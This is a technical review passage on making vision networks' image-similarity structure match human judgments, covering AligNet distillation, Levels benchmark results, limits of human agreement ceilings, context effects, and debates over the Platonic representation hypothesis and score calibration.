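The later paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues allows a test at both scales. They fitted a linear transformation with the same penalty as the global transform, but replaced each single choice with VICE's estimate of how likely people were to make each of the three choices. They then compared seven networks with human ratings of image pairs, using the mixed set for coarse structure and the five single-domain sets for finer structure. The figures are rank correlations:

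| Network | Mixed set, before | Mixed set, after | Single domains, before | Single domains, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.249 | 0.379 | 0.330 | 0.320 |
| ViT-B | 0.092 | 0.278 | 0.234 | 0.237 |
| ViT-L | 0.118 | 0.231 | 0.221 | 0.234 |
| CapPa | 0.347 | 0.644 | 0.383 | 0.434 |
| DINOv1 | 0.299 | 0.631 | 0.474 | 0.426 |
| DINOv2 | 0.479 | 0.653 | 0.462 | 0.452 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 0.386 | 0.703 | 0.329 | 0.430 |

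The correlation rose for every network on the mixed set, by 0.22 on average. Within single domains, the average gain was only 0.01, and three networks got worse. SigLIP improved by 0.10, so fitting coarse choices can sometimes help at a finer scale. However, DINOv1, which initially had the best fine structure, fell by 0.05.

The cause is probably the choice of data more than the linear transformation. Attarian and colleagues fitted matrices to similarity judgments of 16 bird species, in which people chose which of two photographs was more like a third. The original VGG16 vectors predicted 67.8 per cent of the choices, reweighting individual features raised this to 78.0 per cent, and the best full matrix reached 90.3 per cent. That matrix also let the similarity between two birds depend on their order, which gLocal cannot do. Accuracy was lower for photographs left out of the fitting.

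A linear transformation fitted to fine-grained human judgments can therefore bring fine structure much closer to those judgments. But Attarian and colleagues fitted only judgments of birds, and weights that Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths fitted to judgments of animals predicted judgments of fruit and furniture poorly. A single matrix may not be able to correct the fine structure of every domain at once.

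## AligNet: fine-tuning networks on simulated human judgments

A linear transformation can only rearrange the information already in a network's final vectors. Fine-tuning continues the training and changes the weights in every layer, so it can alter more but needs more examples. AligNet, the method in the 2025 paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues, fits one network to human odd-one-out choices, uses it to generate these examples, and trains other networks on them.

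### Too few photographs for direct training

The 4.7 million THINGS choices involve only 1,854 photographs. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that powerful vision networks immediately overfit such a small set and forget many of their earlier skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained DINOv1 and SigLIP directly on these choices with a range of settings. In almost every case, the network became worse at recognising ImageNet classes from one labelled example each. It also agreed with the THINGS choices less often than the same network fine-tuned with AligNet, although AligNet's fine-tuning uses none of the THINGS photographs.

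The shortage of photographs may not be the only reason. AligNet kept most of its benefit for one-example recognition even with up to 100 times fewer photographs or triplets. The researchers suspect it also matters how the triplets are chosen and whether the network learns from single choices or from probabilities.

### A teacher fitted to human uncertainty

Muttenthaler and colleagues used SigLIP-So400m as the teacher, the network that imitates human judgments. It learned to match images with captions and represents each image as a vector of 1,152 numbers. They left its weights unchanged and fitted a linear transformation of its vectors to the THINGS choices.

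Most THINGS triplets have only one answer, which may reflect one person's unusual view. The researchers therefore replaced the answers with probabilities from VICE, the statistical model of THINGS choices. VICE gives each object a mean and a variance on every dimension. The researchers drew 50 sets of values from these distributions, calculated the probability of each choice for every set and averaged the results. The loss for one triplet is:

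L_soft = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over the three pairs in the triplet. For each pair, p is VICE's probability that people would judge it the most similar, and q is the teacher's probability, computed from the inner products of the transformed vectors. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The full objective adds the penalty from the global transform, λ‖W − mI‖², which discourages large changes to the original similarity structure.

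Take the dog, the wolf and the lorry, with invented values for people and the teacher:

| Pair | People (p) | Teacher's inner product | Teacher (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Dog–lorry | 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| Wolf–lorry | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.30 |

The teacher's most similar pair is already right, but the loss is 0.37 because people are much more certain of it. A loss based on single choices would have pushed the wolf and the lorry together if the only recorded answer had come from someone who picked the dog, whereas here that choice has a weight of only 6 per cent.

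On THINGS, the transformation raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.24 to 61.7 per cent. The paper gives a human ceiling of 66.67 per cent, slightly below the 68 per cent in the later THINGS data.

### Ten million triplets from ImageNet

The teacher can judge any photograph, so the researchers applied it to the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet. They sorted the transformed vectors into 500 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of 500 centres and repeatedly adjusts the centres. To make a triplet, they picked two photographs at random from one cluster and a third from another. They made ten million triplets because they found that using more did not further improve results on other tasks.

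The researchers call these clusters superordinate categories, but most must be much narrower than *animal* or *vehicle*. With 500 clusters for 1,000 classes, the average cluster is only about twice the size of an ImageNet class. Some clusters may contain little more than a few similar dog breeds.

For each triplet, the teacher's three inner products give three probabilities, together called a soft label. Suppose the teacher, now fitted to human choices, gives inner products of 4.1 for a dog and a wolf from one cluster, 1.0 for the dog and a lorry, and 1.4 for the wolf and the lorry. The soft label is then 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06.

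### Distillation into the students

The networks that learn from the soft labels are the students, and this kind of training is called distillation. The loss has the same form as before:

L_AligNet = Σ p log(p/q)

Now p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. The researchers divide the student's inner products by a temperature of 100, a value they found by trial, before turning them into probabilities. The teacher's temperature is 1.

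The invented network from earlier, with the dog at (4, 3, 0), the wolf at (3, 4, 0) and the lorry at (0, 3, 4), can serve as the student:

| Pair | Teacher (p) | Student's inner product | Divided by 100 | Student (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 0.90 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Dog–lorry | 0.04 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Wolf–lorry | 0.06 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The loss is 0.63, even though the student would already choose the lorry. To match the teacher exactly, the student's inner product for dog and wolf would have to exceed the one for dog and lorry by 311 instead of 15. The wolf would also have to be slightly closer to the lorry than the dog is, because the soft label covers all three pairs.

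The full objective adds a penalty on changes to the student's weights:

L_AligNet + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ stands for all the weights before fine-tuning and θ for the current ones. The penalty is meant to preserve the student's existing fine structure. Like the penalty on W, it uses no human judgments.

### Agreement on Levels after fine-tuning

Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned seven students and tested them on Levels, whose triplets are sorted by scale. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each student chose the same image as most people, with the change in percentage points in brackets:

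| Network | Coarse | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 67.09 (+27.01) | 58.93 (+7.63) | 93.80 (+1.57) |
| ViT-B | 67.72 (+31.62) | 60.02 (+13.98) | 93.99 (+5.26) |
| ViT-L | 68.60 (+33.15) | 59.51 (+18.76) | 94.24 (+0.57) |
| CapPa | 66.06 (+23.07) | 60.21 (+10.85) | 93.09 (+22.72) |
| DINOv1 | 65.70 (+13.26) | 62.92 (0) | 94.03 (+3.94) |
| DINOv2 | 68.56 (+11.18) | 62.24 (+4.52) | 93.45 (+3.71) |
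| SigLIP ViT-B | 68.47 (+21.59) | 60.94 (+7.50) | 93.75 (+11.79) |
| *Human agreement ceiling* | 61.92 | 65.92 | 89.21 |

After AligNet fine-tuning, all seven student networks exceed the human ceiling on coarse and class-boundary triplets but remain 3.0 to 7.0 points below it on fine-grained triplets.

All seven fine-tuned student networks cover 113 to 123 per cent of the distance from guessing to the ceiling on coarse triplets, but only 79 to 91 per cent on fine-grained ones. Unmodified networks usually cover more of that distance on fine-grained triplets than on coarse ones.

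The figures above come from the supplement, and the main text differs in two places. It gives ViT-L's 93.24 per cent as the best class-boundary score, which must be a misprint because ViT-L started at 93.67 and the paper reports an improvement. It also gives DINOv2's 68.56 per cent as the best coarse score, although ViT-L scored 68.60.

The main text lists DINOv1's fine-grained score of 62.92 per cent among the "increased accuracies", but the supplement gives the same figure before and after AligNet and states that the score did not change. An exact tie is a little surprising with so many triplets, and the network may well have gained on some and lost on others. DINOv1 has the highest fine-grained score after realignment, although it is the only student that AligNet did not improve at that level.

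On the coarse scores, fine-tuning adds almost nothing to a linear transformation for SigLIP ViT-B, which reached 68.17 per cent with the transformation alone. ViT-L, however, reached only 41.84 per cent with the transformation, compared with 68.60 per cent after AligNet. Its final vectors apparently held too little coarse structure for a linear transformation to recover, but fine-tuning could change the earlier layers and use the teacher's outputs on a million new photographs.

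### Why the fine level lags behind

AligNet's human data come almost entirely from coarse comparisons. The THINGS choices never involve comparing two photographs of the same kind of object, which every fine-grained triplet in Levels requires.

The sampling adds to this bias because one of the three photographs always comes from a different cluster, so the students never train on three photographs from the same cluster. A soft label still contains a little fine-grained information, because it records which of the two photographs from one cluster is closer to the third. In the example, this is the difference between 0.06 and 0.04, which is small next to the 0.90 for dog and wolf.

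Adding triplets from within a single cluster might help, but the teacher's labels for them would not be very reliable. After its own realignment, the teacher agreed with people on 68.03 per cent of coarse triplets and only 58.86 per cent of fine-grained ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test within-cluster triplets. They compared their sampling with random triplets, which worked consistently worse, and with triplets based on ImageNet labels, which worked equally well. Both comparisons measured one-example recognition, not fine-grained agreement with people.

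### Why fine-grained scores still rose

The researchers call the fine-grained gains surprising because neither the teacher nor the students had learned from human judgments at that level. They suggest that coarse information from humans and the teacher's own local structure combine into a space closer to human similarity in general.

Two comparisons help to separate these influences. In one, the researchers applied a linear transformation to each student and did no fine-tuning. In the other, they distilled the original teacher without first fitting it to THINGS. Averaged over the seven students, the Levels scores were:

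| Vectors | Coarse | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.5 | 51.6 | 86.7 |
| Linear transformation | 55.4 | 50.4 | 90.0 |
| Distillation from the unaligned teacher | 54.7 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| AligNet | 67.5 | 60.7 | 93.8 |

On fine-grained triplets, distillation from the unaligned teacher accounts for 5.9 of the 9.0 points that AligNet gains on average, so about two thirds of that improvement needed no human judgments. On coarse triplets, the same distillation accounts for less than half of the gain.

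The teacher's fine structure probably explains much of this. The teacher scored 57.27 per cent on fine-grained triplets before realignment. All five students that started below that score improved when they learned from the unaligned teacher, while the two that started above it, DINOv1 and DINOv2, got worse.

The DINO networks scored much higher when the teacher had been fitted to human choices. DINOv2 rose from 57.72 to 62.24 per cent with the aligned teacher but fell to 55.31 with the unaligned one. DINOv1 stayed at 62.92 with the aligned teacher but fell to 59.76 with the unaligned one. So coarse human judgments can improve fine-grained agreement through distillation, even though fitting a linear transformation to them lowered the fine-grained scores of five of the seven students.

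The ratings that Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths collected support this account. Within single domains, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.35 for the original students, 0.44 after distillation from the unaligned teacher and 0.47 after AligNet. On the mixed set, AligNet raised the average from 0.28 to 0.70. Among the single domains, AligNet clearly helped with animals and automobiles, but the researchers saw no apparent difference between the methods for fruits, furniture and vegetables. They suggest this is because THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and automobiles.

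### How the categories moved

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how far pairs of ImageNet photographs moved together or apart. They standardised the distances before and after fine-tuning, so that a general increase in scale would not count as a change. These are the average changes for ViT-B, in standard deviations, with examples from Lampinen and Greff:

| Categories the two photographs share | Example | Change in distance |
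|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Two golden retrievers | −1.73 |
| Basic | A poodle and a golden retriever | −1.51 |
| Superordinate | An owl and a poodle | −0.75 |
| None of these | An owl and a lorry | +0.40 |

The original ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits. After fine-tuning, lizards moved closer to other animals and further from unrelated categories. Lampinen and Greff describe a similar error with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision networks pick the cat because of features such as background colour and texture.

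Student networks trained in different ways had quite different similarity structures before fine-tuning, but these nearly converged afterwards. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the convergence to the human category hierarchy. But the students also shared a teacher, which alone would tend to make them more alike.

Fine-grained agreement with people depends on which two of three photographs lie closest together, so it can improve whether the whole class contracts or spreads out. A contracting class therefore does not show that the network arranges its photographs as people do. In ViT-B, distillation from the unaligned teacher moved photographs of the same class apart by about 1.8 standard deviations, yet the fine-grained score rose from 46.04 to 57.04 per cent.

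### A human check within categories

The two versions of ViT-B, one distilled from the aligned teacher and one from the unaligned teacher, therefore represent photographs of the same thing differently. To find out which version was closer to people, the researchers searched each ImageNet class for the pairs on which the versions disagreed most. They kept 100 pairs that the AligNet version represented as much more similar than the other version did, and 100 for which the reverse was true.

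In an online experiment, 49 people rated how similar in content the two photographs in each pair were, from 1 to 5. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the AligNet version represented as more similar. Across the 200 pairs, human ratings correlated at 0.641 with similarity in the AligNet version. Their correlation with similarity in the other version was −0.122, which was not significantly different from zero.

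This is good evidence that fitting the teacher to human choices changed how the student organised images within classes, and that the change reflected what the images show. In examples such as two photographs of a red panda, the unaligned version seemed to separate images by colour, style or pixelation, while the AligNet version kept them together.

The result is less informative about ordinary fine-grained judgments. The researchers told participants to ignore superficial visual features, whereas participants in Levels could use both perceptual and semantic reasons. The pairs were also extreme cases, so someone who agreed with one version would almost inevitably disagree with the other. Finally, the comparison leaves out the original ViT-B, so it cannot show how much AligNet improved on it.

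### Uncertainty and response times

AligNet also brought the students' uncertainty closer to people's. Participants in Levels took a median of 2.04 seconds on class-boundary triplets, 3.07 on fine-grained and 3.25 on coarse. Within each type, they took longer on triplets that people disagreed about more, with correlations of 0.325 for coarse, 0.364 for fine-grained and 0.443 for class-boundary triplets. Response time is therefore a reasonable but noisy sign of uncertainty.

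Fine-tuning with AligNet raised the correlation between a network's uncertainty and human response times for every student at every level. Before fine-tuning, the correlation on coarse triplets was at most 0.184. The main text reports 0.479 to 0.506 for coarse triplets after fine-tuning, but the supplement gives coarse values close to 0.4 and class-boundary values close to 0.5, so the higher range may belong to the class-boundary triplets. Either way, the improvement on coarse triplets is large.

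Distillation from the unaligned teacher produced weaker correlations for every student and every type of triplet, and even reduced them for DINOv2. The human probabilities in the first stage therefore seem to matter for uncertainty as well as choices, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using probabilities from the effect of simply fitting THINGS.

### Recognition with few examples and unfamiliar images

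Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the new structure helps with recognition. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its vectors.

The one-shot test gives the classifier one labelled photograph per class. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on a set of cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold. Students of the unaligned teacher did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from distillation itself. The aligned teacher still gave a small but statistically significant advantage.

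The gains were more consistent on BREEDS, four tests in which the training and test photographs come from different subclasses. AligNet improved every network on all four tests, especially ViT-B. Even the teacher's original version improved after fine-tuning on AligNet. A network scores well on these tests by placing, for example, unfamiliar kinds of dog near familiar ones, so the tests mainly measure the coarse structure that AligNet strengthens.

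A network trained from scratch on AligNet alone matched the pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS tests. In the one-shot ImageNet test, however, it reached only about 27 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for SigLIP ViT-B. A network can learn broad relations well from AligNet's triplets, but they cannot replace ordinary training for telling 1,000 classes apart.

AligNet also improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. The largest gain was 9.5 percentage points, for CapPa. The researchers describe the improvements in robustness as comparable to the best specialised methods, but this depends on which method is used for comparison. With AligNet, ViT-B reached 15.2 per cent on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately misleading images, reached 8.8 per cent, but other ways of training the same architecture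 reached 37.4 and 50 per cent.

Most networks improved a little on corrupted images and on drawings or sculptures of objects, but the SigLIP networks got slightly worse. SigLIP2, a newer version which started with stronger vectors, gained little accuracy or lost some on the ImageNet robustness tests.

AligNet barely affected a much finer kind of similarity. In another dataset, people judged which of two distorted image patches looked more like an original. Most students improved slightly, but DINOv1 became significantly worse on one of the task's two parts. The task uses the early layers, which AligNet changes less than the later ones.

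### Limits of the method

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not account for context. The networks also leave out higher-order relations (relations between relations), such as an analogy between two pairs of objects.

People's representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, but AligNet gives every student the same target. VICE's probabilities can show how divided people are over a triplet, but not who would give which answer. The researchers add that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so a technical system may not benefit from matching them perfectly.

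## How far people themselves fix the fine-grained answer

Even after realignment, networks agree with people less on fine-grained triplets than people agree with one another. Some of the disagreement between networks and people may arise because people who see three photographs of dachshunds don't all pick the same one as the odd one out.

### Why a network can beat the ceiling

In Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored a network against the majority of the people who judged a triplet, but scored each person against the majority of the others. The table applies both methods to five people and a network that always picks the most popular image. It counts a tie as half a match.

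| Votes for the three images | One person against the other four | Network against the majority | Network against each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0–0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1–0 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 3–1–1 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 3–2–0 | 30% | 100% | 60% |

With a 4–1 split, four people match the majority of the others and one does not, so the average score is 80 per cent. If a different person dissents on each of five such triplets, all five people score 80 per cent and the network scores 100. With a 3–2 split, people score below chance, because leaving out one of the three creates a tie and leaving out one of the two leaves a majority against that person.

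The last column shows another way of scoring. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares networks with individual participants, and calculates the ceiling by scoring the human majority vote as if it were a network's answer. In the table, no network that gives everyone the same answer could beat the majority vote by this method. So a network that beats the ceiling in Levels has predicted the typical answer better than one person does, but it hasn't judged similarity better than people.

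### What a score below the ceiling means

Five answers are only a rough guide to what most people think. Suppose that 70 per cent of people would pick one photograph from a triplet and 30 per cent another. In groups of five, a person would match the majority of the other four about 61 per cent of the time, while a network that always picked the more popular photograph would match the majority of all five about 84 per cent of the time. A network could therefore probably score well above the fine-grained ceiling of 65.92 per cent.

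A network that scores below the ceiling predicts the majority answer less well than an ordinary person does. Disagreement among people can't explain the gap by itself, because it lowers people's scores too.

But the network's choices may be ones that some people would make. Suppose three people judge by posture and two by colour, on triplets where posture and colour give different answers. The ceiling is 30 per cent, as in the last row of the table. A network that judges by colour scores zero, although it agrees with two of the five people every time. Only a comparison with individuals would reveal this agreement, but the scores on Levels compare networks with the majority.

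### Stable differences between people

People have consistent habits of judgment. On THINGS, they repeated their own choices far more often than they matched other people's. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) measures such habits for faces. A model fitted to about 130 of a person's own similarity judgments predicted that person's other choices 64.2 per cent of the time. The majority vote of about 23 other people predicted them 62.5 per cent of the time, and a model without individual differences 60.9 per cent. Accounting for personal habits therefore improved prediction by only a few percentage points.

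Differences between people can also make their pooled answers look inconsistent. For example, three people might rank three distorted images by how close they are to an original. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two out of three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A network with a fixed vector for each image can produce only one ranking, so it must contradict the majority on at least one pair.

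*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) finds milder inconsistencies. If people favour A over B and B over C, they should favour A over C at least as strongly as they favour A over B or B over C. About 30 per cent of sets of three images broke this rule, as did more than 90 per cent of sets of five. The paper argues that differences between people may be enough to explain this, even if each person is consistent. Chance probably explains some of the violations too, since each comparison had only 40 answers.

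Culture could have similar effects on a larger scale. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention this possibility but did not measure it. If the participants in a study share a background, they may agree with each other more than the wider population would, which would make the ceiling too high. A network could then fall short of the ceiling and still match people from elsewhere. Expertise could matter too, since a dog breeder may notice features that most people overlook.

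### How the third image changes the question

In the dog and wolf triplets, replacing the lorry with a fox changes which features can determine the answer. With three dachshunds, even breed can't determine it, so people may reasonably choose by different features.

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still predict human judgments well if the weight of each dimension depends on the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* applies a similar idea to networks. Its model uses a context image c to produce a matrix B_c, and computes the similarity of images i and j as

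sᵢⱼ = (B_c xᵢ) · (B_c xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two images' vectors after a linear transformation, scaled to length 1. The matrix has only 16 or 32 rows, compared with 768 numbers in each vector, so it picks out a few directions that depend on the context.

The human choices come from Roads and Love, whose participants saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers made a triplet from these two and one of the unpicked images, treating the unpicked image as the odd one out and the query as the context. In one triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the query is a deer, the human choice is the canoe, and the context-sensitive model also picks the canoe.

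The researchers trained the model on about a million triplets and tested it on 125,710 others. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Network | Before fitting | Linear transformation only | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
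| ViT with AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Context adds 6.7 to 10.0 percentage points over the linear transformation alone. The paper's statistical analysis gives slightly different gains for some networks, but all are clearly above zero. The AligNet versions gain about as much as the originals, so realigning a network's coarse structure does not substitute for information about context.

The researchers didn't report gains by scale. They also removed every triplet in which two images came from the same ImageNet class, so the results don't cover three photographs of one breed.

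The task may also exaggerate the effect of context. Participants compared the images with the query, not with each other, but the model without context never receives the query. If B_c were just the query's vector, the similarity would be (c · xᵢ)(c · xⱼ). When both factors are positive, this is highest for the two images closest to the query. Some of the gain may therefore come from comparing each image with the query, without changing how features are weighted. In an ordinary triplet, the third image is the only context, and this experiment does not measure its effect.

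### Meaning and appearance

Two images can be similar in meaning or in appearance. A drawing and a photograph of a dachshund show the same kind of animal but look different, whereas a black dachshund and a black cat on the same sofa may look much alike. The similarity judgments in THINGS mostly reflect meaning. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced NIGHTS, a dataset of judgments that depend more on appearance.

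An image generator made three images from the same prompt, for example three images of a dog. The images differed in properties such as pose, viewpoint, colour and the number of objects. Participants saw one image as a reference and chose which of the other two was more similar to it, so the chance level was 50 per cent.

Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that are almost automatic and that everyone shares. They began with 100,000 triplets and kept only the 20,019 with at least six unanimous votes. This filter is severe, because even if 90 per cent of people would choose the same image, seven votes would be unanimous only about half the time. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), where people compared pairs of items by meaning, 28.8 per cent of comparisons were unanimous and another 46.9 per cent had a majority.

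Combining the vectors of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, gave 90.8 per cent agreement with people's choices on NIGHTS without any fitting. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the combination. Their loss falls to zero once the image people chose is at least 0.05 closer to the reference, in cosine distance, than the other image. The resulting measure, DreamSim, reached 96.2 per cent on triplets left out of training.

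Fine-tuning on NIGHTS also improved agreement with people on BAPPS, a dataset of small image patches with distortions such as blur, but reduced it on THINGS. Fu and colleagues suggest that quick judgments depend more on appearance than on category. NIGHTS can't establish this, because the images in each triplet share a category. But the drop on THINGS shows that training a network to match people on one type of similarity can make it worse at matching them on another.

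In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks on NIGHTS judgments and tested them on other tasks. Object counting improved in 35 of 36 comparisons. The networks also got better at finding photographs of the same piece of clothing; DINO's first result was correct 11.7 per cent of the time, up from 8.0. Fine-tuning on the same number of THINGS triplets made performance on both tasks worse overall. However, fine-tuning on NIGHTS reduced accuracy at classifying natural images, including fine-grained categories. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that this is because images that look alike can belong to different categories.

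THINGS has a single photograph per concept, which makes it harder to separate meaning from appearance. Suppose the photographed wolf is standing in snow. People who judge by meaning might give the same answer for another photograph of a wolf, but a network's vector could change considerably. With only one photograph, researchers can't tell whether the network misplaces wolves in general or responds to the snow.

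### Rocks and noisy ratings

Fine-grained agreement between people and models can also look weak because there are too few human judgments. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models that take both images and text. Both rated how similar pairs of rocks looked, from 1 to 9, using 360 photographs, 12 from each of 30 geological categories. For most models, average ratings for pairs of categories correlated strongly with people's, but ratings for individual pairs of rocks correlated only modestly. Sanders and colleagues think noise is the likely reason, because most of the 64,620 pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings.

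Sanders and colleagues then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space so that distances matched the order of the ratings as closely as possible. They used these distances to predict how people in another experiment had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. Distances based on ratings from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 83.5 per cent for distances based on human ratings. They suggest that the model's ratings are a "denoised" version of human similarity.

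If so, some of the apparent disagreement on individual pairs comes from the human data. But GPT-4o's ratings may also reflect some geology, since rating rocks of the same type as more similar would help predict the responses of people who had learned those types. GPT-4o's advantage nearly disappeared (92.8 against 92.1 per cent) when the researchers added five more dimensions and let the weights vary.

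GPT-4o also differed from people in a way that is hard to attribute to noise. Its dimensions correlated with theirs at 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red–green hue. When the researchers gave the model's space two more dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. The model therefore seems to represent hue but give it less weight than people do.

### What noise and ambiguity can explain

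The fine-grained ceiling in Levels is 34 points below perfect agreement. Careless answers, small groups of judges and real disagreement about what matters can all contribute to this gap, and none of them is a flaw in a network.

The gap between the networks and the ceiling is harder to attribute to disagreement among people. People agree slightly more on fine-grained triplets than on coarse ones, yet the realigned networks exceed the ceiling only on the coarse ones. If human disagreement were the main obstacle, the coarse triplets should be harder for the networks. A network could still fall short by consistently matching the answers of a minority of people, but that would be a difference in criteria, not noise.

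NIGHTS provides clearer evidence because everyone who judged a triplet agreed. Some of this agreement must be luck, since seven votes would still match on about one in 64 triplets if people were evenly divided. But fine-tuning reduced the error on new triplets from 9.2 to 3.8 per cent. A network can't learn to predict random errors in new human answers, so most of the original error came from shared human preferences that the networks did not match before fine-tuning. The remaining 3.8 per cent could be largely noise.

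## Whether models' fine distinctions track real differences

The networks' disagreement with people on NIGHTS was partly systematic, but systematic disagreement can have very different causes. A network that groups dachshund photographs in an unexpected way may be responding to the dogs' ages, a real difference between the dogs that most people would overlook, or to whether the photographer used a flash, which is only a difference between the photographs.

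A distinction is more likely to be real if independently trained models share it, if it predicts facts the models were not trained on, and if it holds in a new setting, such as a different background or camera. Each test can mislead when used alone.

### The Platonic hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, a distinction that many capable models make probably matches a real difference in the world.

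Their main evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models trained only on text. The vision model represents 1,024 Wikipedia images, and the language model represents their captions. The score measures how much each item's ten nearest neighbours overlap between the two models. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The two models shared about 1.35 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

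### Calibration with shuffled captions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that large models can seem more alike simply because they are large. CKA gives even unrelated vectors a score above zero, and this chance score grows with the number of dimensions in the vectors relative to the number of images. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Large models have more layers to compare, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of comparisons even if the models have nothing in common.

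Their calibration estimates how high the score would be by chance. They shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, then compute the score exactly as before, including the search for the best pair of layers. After repeating this many times, they find the threshold c that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score s is above c, the calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

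and otherwise it is zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.40. Both have a calibrated score of 0.50, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The overlap expected by chance depends only on the numbers of neighbours and images, so it is the same for small and large models.

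The Aristotelian hypothesis, named after Plato's student, holds that models converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to each other. It does not cover how close the items are, because the models tested did not agree on that. The study that proposed it also found little evidence of convergence in global structure.

### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on the size of similarities. The comparison lacks a global measure that ignores these sizes.

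They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. In the invented network of dog, wolf, fox and lorry, the links are dog–wolf (0.04), dog–fox (0.20) and wolf–lorry (0.52). The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links whose lengths differed between the models. When a 10 per cent difference in length reduced the weight to 0.39, nearest-neighbour overlap kept 39 per cent of its value and tree overlap kept 35 per cent. The increase with model size also weakened, which is more important than the drop in scores because the weighting can only lower them. They concluded that models converge on relations at both scales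 but much less on distances.

However, the spanning tree partly reflects local structure. Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that, unless there are ties, it contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the invented example, these links make up the whole tree, because the dog and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbours, the fox's is the dog and the lorry's is the wolf. In real models, about 88 per cent of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The other links matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increased with model size. Tree overlap therefore adds little evidence of global convergence.

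### How calibration can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues also argued that the calibration itself can remove a global trend. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.10, while another has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.45. Calibrating the highest CKA, from the first pair, against the highest chance level, from the second, gives (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about 0.27. Calibrating the first pair against its own chance level would give 0.56. If the highest chance level rises faster than the highest CKA as models grow, a rising trend can disappear or reverse.

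The effect varied widely across four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between model size and the highest CKA score:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

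Their explanation is incomplete. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, although they had predicted it would not. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to rule out a chance trend.

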